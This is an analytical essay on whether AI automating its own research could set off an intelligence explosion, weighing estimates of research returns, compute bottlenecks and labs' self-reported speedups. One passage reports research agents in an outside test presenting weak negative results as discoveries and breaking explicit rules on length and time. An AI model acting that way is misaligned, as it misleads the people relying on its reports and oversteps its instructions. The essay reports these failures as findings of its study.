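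|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 15.2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 51 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 40 doublings (about a trillionfold) | 343 | 40 | 14.0 |

The value of $r$ changes the time needed for a thousandfold gain by only a factor of two, but changes the time for a trillionfold gain by a factor of more than twenty. If the first doubling took a month, the makers of system A could close their millionfold gap in 11 months if $r$ is 1.25, and in a little over four years if $r$ is 0.8.

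$r$ determines whether progress accelerates, and $\lambda$ affects how sharply. If $r$ is 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last when $\lambda$ is 1, but 0.97 times as long when $\lambda$ is 0.2.

If $r$ is 1.25 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 15 times the first doubling time. No real algorithm can be infinitely efficient, so $r$ has to fall at some point.

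### Young methods and mature ones

A young method can improve quickly even if its $r$ is no higher than a mature method's. Suppose $r$ is 1 for both, and researchers have put 1,000 person-years into the young method and 100,000 into the mature one. Doubling a method's efficiency then takes as much work as has already gone into it, which is another 1,000 person-years for the young method and another 100,000 for the mature one. AIs that did the work of 100,000 researchers would need about four days for the young method and a year for the mature one, if experiments didn't slow them down. The rapid early gains in the NanoGPT speedrun are therefore not evidence that $r$ was high.

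The returns should also be higher for a method far from the efficiency limit. At the limit, $r$ is zero because further research doesn't help. In their forecast for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume that $r$ falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero.

Under this assumption, software progress could accelerate with system A but not with system B, even though the two systems do the same work. Suppose $r$ is 2 for the old reference algorithm, which is eight orders of magnitude below the limit, and falls by 0.25 for each order of magnitude gained. System A has six orders of magnitude left and an $r$ of 1.5. If it took over the research on itself, progress would accelerate until it had gained two orders of magnitude, and then slow down. System B has two orders of magnitude left and an $r$ of 0.5, so its progress would slow down from the start.

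Davidson and Houlden say the straight line could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit if the remaining gains required enormous experiments, or they might stay high until the last order of magnitude. The historical cases include both patterns. Integer-programming solvers improved steadily for two decades, whereas methods for building search trees made nearly all their gains within a year.

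Eth and Davidson give another reason why returns might fall. Computing clusters have grown quickly, and some algorithms work only at large scales, so researchers could keep finding easy improvements at scales nobody had tried. On fixed hardware, those improvements would run out. They would probably run out sooner for a language model, which thousands of people have already tuned for the largest clusters, than for a new paradigm that had just started running on them.

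However, a method's distance from the limit matters more than its age. Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like system that would be new but already efficient when it first worked. Its $r$ could then be lower than that of an older method that still wasted most of its computation.

### Measuring the returns

The simplest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. American productivity, for example, grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an $r$ of about 0.27. Erdil and colleagues get 0.25 with a more careful statistical method. They also estimated $r$ for five kinds of software, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results.

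| Field | What improves | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Productivity | 0.25 |
| Computer chess | Computing time | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Computing time | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training compute | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of training data | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | Computing time | 3.5 |

The chess estimate has the best data. It is based on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how many Elo points it adds. The researchers converted those points into equivalent reductions in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests. The estimate is only a little over one standard error (0.15) from the threshold of 1.

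For each of the other kinds of software, the researchers' only measure of output was an average rate of improvement over several years. They began with a broad range of possible values for $r$ and narrowed it using that rate and the number of people publishing in the field. For computer vision, the resulting 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. None of the estimates above 1 is statistically distinguishable from 1. Some are also based on how much computation or data training takes, which is the wrong measure because the growth model uses the number of copies the same chips can run.

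More data would not necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues had 66 yearly observations of the American economy, but research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that the observations were only about as useful as three for telling $\lambda$ and $\beta$ apart. They could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The ratio $r$ is easier to estimate, but only if we assume that research effort affects productivity.

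Deciding whose effort to count is also hard. For a chess program, one could count the few people who write leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The smaller group usually grows faster when a field is new, which makes $r$ look lower. For algorithms in general, Sherry and Thompson found a median improvement of 28% a year on very large problems. Eth and Davidson divide this by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, roughly 7% a year, to estimate an $r$ of about 4. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, though. If the number of people who do had grown by 14% a year, the same calculation would give an $r$ of 2.

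Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give more recent estimates for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measure effort by the number of published papers, their central estimate is higher than for computer vision, and the whole 90% range lies above 1. But a count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the shortcuts between layers in a Transformer, which came largely from computer vision.

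They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget from late 2022 onwards. Staff grew at a rate of about 0.85 a year and compute at about 1.3, expressed as natural logarithms. Weighting compute at about two thirds, because it makes up roughly that share of research spending, gives

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

The 1.1 in the numerator is the yearly growth rate of training efficiency, the natural logarithm of a threefold gain. Nobody knows the yearly gain well, as the earlier estimates for language models showed, and $r$ is proportional to its logarithm.

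| Assumed yearly gain from algorithms | Source of the gain | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han's small models | 0.4 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 0.95 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 2.0 |

The disagreement over how fast algorithms have been improving is therefore large enough that $r$ could be above or below the threshold. The growth in research effort is also uncertain, because OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work, and academic staff and computing budgets have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Counting them would lower the denominator and raise $r$. But Ho and Whitfill calculate that scarce compute for experiments could cut the relevant returns to a third, which would put all their estimates below 1.

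They also doubt that the model applies to such a situation at all. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas the research done by AIs might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so in the model, enough copies of a brilliant researcher could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some ideas depend on earlier ones.

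### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Eth and Davidson guess that $r$ is currently between 1 and 4, and that it would be between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden start with the estimate for computer vision, adjust it five times, and settle on 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

| Adjustment | Reason | Resulting $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
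| Double it | More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Raise it by about 45% | Fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar gains come on top | 4 |
| Cut it by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers have no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Researchers will have found more of the easy gains by 2030 | 1.2 |

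The adjustments, especially the doubling, affect the result more than the original measurement does. The doubling is Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how many extra copies of a researcher a gain in ability is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and they chose 2. Without the doubling, the other steps give an $r$ of about 0.4, and progress slows down.

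Ability should surely count for something, since a million copies of GPT-2 would be of little use to a research laboratory. But the number of extra copies that a gain in ability is worth is a guess, and the central estimate is above the threshold only because of that guess. Davidson and Houlden's range implies a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%.

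### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden simulate what would follow once AI had taken over all the research at an AI company. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore increases 900-fold, while the company's computing hardware stays the same. A first general-purpose system that needed a warehouse of chips to do one scientist's job could not supply that much labour until better algorithms had greatly reduced the amount of hardware it needed.

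They measure the results in years of progress at the recent pace, when better software and more compute together increased effective compute tenfold per year. They attribute half of this progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one through software alone means improving software six times as fast as before.

The simulation draws random values for four inputs many times. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of progress happen within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress do. The chance of three years of progress within four months is about 40%, and the chance of ten years of progress in that time is about 10%.

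Davidson and Houlden don't rank the inputs by importance, but they publish the steps of the model, which makes a comparison possible. With every input at its median, the model gives about 4.3 years of progress in one year. The last column of the table shows how this changes when one input moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay put. (The calculation counts a year of progress as eight doublings of software, following their assumption that software has been doubling every three months.)

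| Input | Low | Median | High | Progress in the fastest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1 to 11 years |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times | 1.3 to 6.5 years |
| Distance to the efficiency limit, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 | 3.3 to 5.1 years |
| Returns to extra labour working in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.2 to 4.4 years |

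The returns to research, $r$, matter most, followed by the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves as soon as the AIs take over. The distance to the limit has little effect at the median value of $r$, because progress does not get close to the limit in the first year. If $r$ is 3.6, however, progress nearly reaches the limit within the year, so a distance of six orders of magnitude gives about six years of progress and a distance of 16 gives nearly 16 years. An unrefined first system would therefore matter most if returns were also high.

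Acceleration contributes little to the median result. An eightfold speed-up that stayed constant for a year would give four years of progress. With the median inputs, progress speeds up by about another 30%, begins to slow after about two orders of magnitude, and totals 4.3 years' worth by the end of the year. If $r$ starts at 1 and falls, the total is still about three years. The three-year outcome mainly requires a large initial speed-up and returns that don't drop too soon. The ten-year outcome usually requires sustained acceleration as well.

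Training time could slow this progress, because the largest training runs last months. A laboratory that discovered better methods every week could not use each one in a new model, but it could use part of the efficiency gain to shorten its runs. If methods became 30 times as efficient, for example, it could train with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Davidson and Houlden include this trade-off in a variant of the simulation, and the probabilities barely change. But for this variant they assume that runs can keep getting shorter, which nobody has tested for a frontier model.

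Starting the simulation earlier changes the result more. AI will probably do some of the research before it can do all of it, and find some of the easy improvements that the main simulation leaves for later. In a variant that begins with weaker systems and lets the speed-up build over five years, the chance of ten years of progress happening in one year rises from about 20% to about 30%. This variant uses a median $r$ of 1.7 and a median distance of 14 orders of magnitude, because less of the available progress has happened when it begins.

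### Is sustained acceleration plausible?

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions that their supporters have not justified. He disputes the strong claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for instance, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time, then approaches infinity less than a year later. Thorstad thinks such unusual growth is improbable to begin with, and that anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence.

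He makes four more specific objections. Good ideas become harder to find, and a process can go no faster than its slowest essential step. Physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. Finally, intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the inputs that produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

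In the growth model, $\beta$ already accounts for the difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad acknowledges that supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis often include this difficulty in their models, but he replies that even a modest decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement. The AIs' research capacity also adds up over those rounds, so one has to compare the two.

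His own semiconductor example shows why. He cites a finding that research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law continued only because companies spent much more on research. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an $r$ of about 5, in line with the estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware that Eth and Davidson cite. So $r$ was far above the threshold even though ideas became much harder to find. If chips had been able to design their successors, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, Moore's law would have accelerated.

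That does not show that AI software has similar returns, and other fields have done much worse. Thorstad notes that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

Eth and Davidson also defend the shape of their growth law. A good idea usually improves an algorithm by some percentage, so a steady supply of ideas produces exponential growth. If the difficulty of finding ideas varies over many orders of magnitude, maintaining that supply takes exponentially growing effort. The costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar relationship for decades, although with cumulative production rather than research effort. Eth and Davidson concede that a mistake about the growth law could overturn their whole analysis.

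Thorstad's best point is that evidence from one period can't establish that growth will continue far beyond it. He is responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the idea of ever-improving machines by pointing to the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could. But Turing worked in the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Thorstad's point also applies to Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which allows for another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains. Epoch AI's figures for computer vision imply about 13 doublings in ten years, or four orders of magnitude.

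Human population shows the danger of extrapolating from accelerating growth. Davidson and colleagues use it to show that growth can accelerate for a long time. Population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and its next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Thorstad uses the same history to show that acceleration ends. In 1960, researchers extended the curve and calculated that population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites now has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

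Davidson and colleagues agree that acceleration is always one part of an S-shaped curve. The disagreement is about where the curve bends, and the estimates of $r$ provide little evidence about that. Davidson and Houlden allow for a bend by letting $r$ fall, but they made the decline linear because that was simple.

The objection about intelligence affects how capable the resulting AI would be. The growth model doesn't require intelligence to rise in proportion to efficiency, because extra copies of a system also do research. But an AI with a thousand times the effective compute need not be a thousand times as intelligent in any useful sense. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations for each order of magnitude, three years' worth of progress in one year would add 3.6 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the median member of a profession and the best in 6,000. That is a large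 gain, but far short of Thorstad's target.

His case is therefore stronger against ten years of progress in one year than against three. Fitting ten years of progress into one usually requires returns to stay high over a range where nobody has measured them. Fitting in three depends more on the initial speed-up, and the evidence for that is also thin. It includes a survey of only five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times.

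## Does more research labour bring more algorithmic progress?

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, AI systems increase a company's research labour 900-fold while its chips stay the same. The obvious objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Someone who thinks of a better way to train a network has to train some networks to find out whether it works. With 900 times the labour and the same chips, each researcher would have one nine-hundredth as much computation for experiments. More labour would then help only as far as careful thought can make up for the missing experiments.

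### Labour on a fixed set of chips

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the effective amount of research, $K$ is the compute available for experiments and $L$ is labour, all measured relative to their starting levels. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much compute matters at the start. The exponent $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable, and if it is very negative, the scarcer input determines the output. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is above 1 when the inputs are good substitutes and below 1 when they are poor ones.

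Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^\rho$ shrinks towards zero, and research approaches

$$Y_{\max} = 0.5^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}.$$

With $\rho = -1$, research can at most double, however many researchers there are. With $\rho = -0.2$, it can rise up to 32-fold.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Research with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
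|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The rows hardly differ when labour grows tenfold, so we can learn little from ordinary changes in staffing about what a 900-fold increase would do. At $\rho = -0.2$, that increase would raise research about tenfold, close to the eightfold initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden use as their median. At $\rho = -1$, it would only double research. The ceiling also depends on how much compute matters to begin with. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at $\rho = -0.2$ is about 410-fold.

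A ceiling of 32 would still allow a burst of fast progress, but not endless acceleration. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when algorithms could improve explosively on fixed hardware. If $\sigma$ is below 1, this can happen only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that human researchers would have set off the explosion without AI. If $\sigma$ is above 1, compute is no longer a bottleneck, and an explosion depends on whether the returns to research, $r$, exceed 1.

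### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure $\sigma$. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. When computation becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can replace one with the other will buy much more computation per employee. A company that needs both in fixed proportions will keep the ratio about the same. If companies minimise their costs,

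$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}} + \text{constant},$$

so the slope of the line through the observations is an estimate of $\sigma$.

They fitted two versions of the model and got very different results. In one, research uses raw computation. In the other, it uses experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs, so an experiment needs more computation as those runs grow.

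| Observations used | $\sigma$ with raw computation | $\sigma$ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All 27, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whether computation appears to be a good substitute for research labour depends on whether the input is measured as computation or as near-frontier experiments, because the price of computation fell while the price of those experiments rose. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a full-sized experiment costs a hundred times as much as before. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation. If computation is the input, they were spending more on something that had become cheaper, which suggests that it is a good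 substitute for labour. If experiments are the input, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that labour couldn't replace it.

A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation lowered the estimate of $\sigma$ from 2.58 to −0.10. This favours the version that includes it, because the estimate should not have changed if raw computation were the right input.

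The data are too weak to put much trust in either estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly records of research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would affect $\sigma$ only if the true ratio changed over the decade. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

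Whitfill and Wu say the alternative checks give similar results, which is true of the near-frontier version. In the other version, the main estimate is above 1 but the 0.89 in the last row is below it. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could easily be 1. Taken literally, and with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the 0.89 estimate would cap research at a little over 300 times the starting level.

### Smaller experiments, better chosen

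Tom Davidson also answers this objection with his argument for extrapolating from small experiments. He argues that good researchers can learn more from the same chips by doing this and by using theory and taste to choose which ideas to test.

Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version can represent this argument through a factor $x$, which measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn what would happen at full size. If a run one-thousandth the size is informative enough, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat $x$ as fixed, so it does not affect their estimate of $\sigma$. Davidson in effect expects AI researchers to raise $x$, and if they could keep raising it, a low $\sigma$ would not stop progress.

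Companies have needed more computation for research partly because their largest models kept growing. If hardware were fixed and the largest training run stopped growing, the number of near-frontier experiments they could run would at least stay constant.

Choosing experiments better has a limit, however, because it only avoids those that would have failed. Shrinking experiments has no such obvious limit, but it works only for improvements that are visible in small models.

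Josephson counters that some of the largest gains appear only at scale. He guesses that such improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, nearly all of it from the Transformer and its derivatives. That share seems high. If scale-dependent changes gave a 50-fold gain and the others gave the 3.5-fold gain his group measured, the scale-dependent changes would account for about three quarters of the progress, counted in orders of magnitude.

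His example is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained in 2.8 million chip-hours while American export controls limited its access to the best chips. Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's engineers found ways around a shortage of computation, which supports Davidson's view. But Josephson notes that their most important methods work best in large models, and that 2.8 million chip-hours is still a very large experiment.

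The two views are closer than they seem, because Josephson accepts that mid-sized runs, on up to hundreds of chips, can probably reveal promising scale-dependent improvements. A laboratory with 100,000 chips could run several hundred such experiments at once. That is enough for a few hundred researchers, but a million AI researchers would have to agree on which few hundred ideas to try.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better choices would not help either. Let capability be

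$$C = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until $A$ reaches $T$, and after that they add nothing until someone builds more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to stop helping so abruptly. The milder version is plausible, though, and in that version AI researchers could discover excellent methods that their company was not yet large enough to use.

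### What the laboratories report

By 2026 there was direct evidence on what AI systems contribute to AI research, but most of it came from the companies that sell these systems. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How much faster Claude can make a piece of training code | About 3 times to 52 times, in under a year |
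| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude makes a better research decision than a person | 50% for models of 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent on running coding models internally | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 |

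Gaugr, a company blog, repeats the first of these figures from Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*. In the report, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models, but that a model able to design and build its own successor is "not there yet".

The share that Claude leads comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that an AI "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of the work under close direction. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

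According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic built the index by dividing its model research into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it took and rating how automated it was. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings draw on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. It has not published the categories or their individual scores, so nobody outside the company can check them.

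The index measures how people and AI divide the work, so even if the ratings are right, progress could have sped up by a little or a lot. If Claude reduced the time for the 26% to nothing and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubled the speed of the roughly 64% at level 3, the work would go about 2.4 times as fast.

Anthropic's own conclusion is more modest than the upper figure. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, it reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. By then it was running more than 30,000 agents on research and engineering at any one time, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Some were surely doing routine work, but if each had been worth even a fraction of a good researcher, and if progress depended only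 on labour, Anthropic's pace should easily have doubled.

Staff estimates are higher. Anthropic's researchers thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made them about four times as productive, and technical workers in a METR survey gave figures between 1.4 and 2. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, also warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. An influential trial found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers less productive.

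OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, so it probably understates how much the agents depended on people. Both the claim and the intervention rate rest on OpenAI's own measurements.

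### An outside test of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran the best independent check so far. They wanted a test that an agent could not pass by improving a known score, and they distrusted ordinary peer review. Two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers they both reviewed, and a company can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

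In one experiment, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, a budget for experiments on graphics chips and full access to the web. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

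The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken. Yet they did not make substantial progress on either question. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times, and the reviews identified many of the problems the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. They also broke explicit rules about paper length and how long to spend exploring.

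Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, and both finished with hours left. This matters for the argument about compute, because the agents didn't fail for lack of resources. At least in these two cases, they were limited by poor judgement about how to use what they had, and running more copies of the same agent would probably have produced more papers with the same faults.

Two papers are a small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably didn't come from one model or one badly designed harness. Newer models have since come out, and the result could change quickly.

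Agents do much better when a program can check their work. According to the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues review, models now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but still do badly at complex debugging. The coding agents that set a record on the NanoGPT speedrun could likewise use a timer to check whether each change had worked.

### Why one fast task may not speed up the rest

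Anthropic's 52-fold figure could translate into only a small speedup of research as a whole. Suppose that making training code faster takes up 10% of researchers' time. By the bottleneck formula for a process with several parts, doing that work three times as fast speeds up all the research by a factor of 1.07, and doing it 52 times as fast raises the factor only to 1.11.

Claude's 52-fold speedup on this task is good evidence that it can optimise code, but it would not save that much computation in a full-scale training run. A saving that large would require a company's real training code to run at less than 2% of the speed it could reach, and no company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would leave its code so slow. Experts have already tuned that code, so there is much less left to optimise.

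Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the parts of an algorithm. If training has two parts that use equal resources and AI improves only one of them, training as a whole can never become twice as efficient. Progress would speed up at first, then stall until the AI could improve the other part too.

Some parts also have limited room for improvement, such as how fully a program can use a chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. But the remaining gains in speed may be small, and each test of a new architecture may require a large training run.

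Human code review has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic as Claude has written more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic could remove this bottleneck by letting AI systems review code too, if it trusted them to. The two rejected papers suggest that choosing what to investigate and recognising a good result would be harder to hand over.

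The acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities an AI needs to improve algorithms from those it needs for the rest of the economy. A system could become very good at lowering training costs and solving mathematical problems, and keep accelerating at both, without improving at work that can't be checked automatically. Algorithmic progress would then continue after the first general-purpose system, but some of the abilities people cared about might hardly change.

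### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI systems can speed up AI research without setting off an acceleration that sustains itself. For that, each improvement has to add enough research capacity to pay for the next, harder one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the field is by multiplying three numbers:

$$r \times s \times 6.5 > 1.$$

The returns to research, $r$, measure how much algorithms improve as research effort grows. $r$ is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. The 6.5 converts better algorithms into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for a model. The score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. $s$ is the proportional increase in research effort that one more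 point on the index brings. The condition holds if $s$ is above 0.15, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Suppose that algorithms become twice as efficient, which raises the index by about 4.5 points. If $r$ is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so progress will slow down unless those 4.5 points double research capacity.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the productivity gain so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research capacity by just under half, which is below the threshold. If the gain is only twofold,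 each point has raised productivity by about 4%. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

Two of their assumptions could reverse that conclusion. The first is that algorithms improve threefold a year. With Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. With the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, the threshold would rise to about 37%. The second is the 9% itself, which is an average over more than a year in which AI systems became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of more than 15%. But a researcher who works four times as fast produces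 less than four times as much research if experiments take as long as before.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even as its models improved on other tests. That fits what Kirgis and colleagues found. Flat results are weaker evidence against a future acceleration, because models that get no credit until they complete a task can improve without scoring any higher.

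Tadepalli's paper, from late October 2026, comes out almost exactly in the middle. He objects to models that count research labour as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An acceleration in progress lasts only if both increase fast enough. If AI does a fixed share of the tasks with less and less compute, progress is limited by how fast people can do the rest. The same chips have to do more work if AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient.

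To estimate the first kind of progress, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it could not do before. This gives returns of 3.45, far above the required 1. For the second kind, efficiency, he divides its yearly growth rate of 0.92 (a 2.5-fold gain) by the 0.86 growth rate of research staff, which gives 1.07.

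When he varies all the inputs over their plausible ranges, the acceleration sustains itself in 49% of cases, though he warns that this is not the probability that it will happen. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. The share of cases in which the acceleration sustains itself also rises with the speed of efficiency gains, from zero in the slowest fifth of cases to 85% in the fastest fifth.

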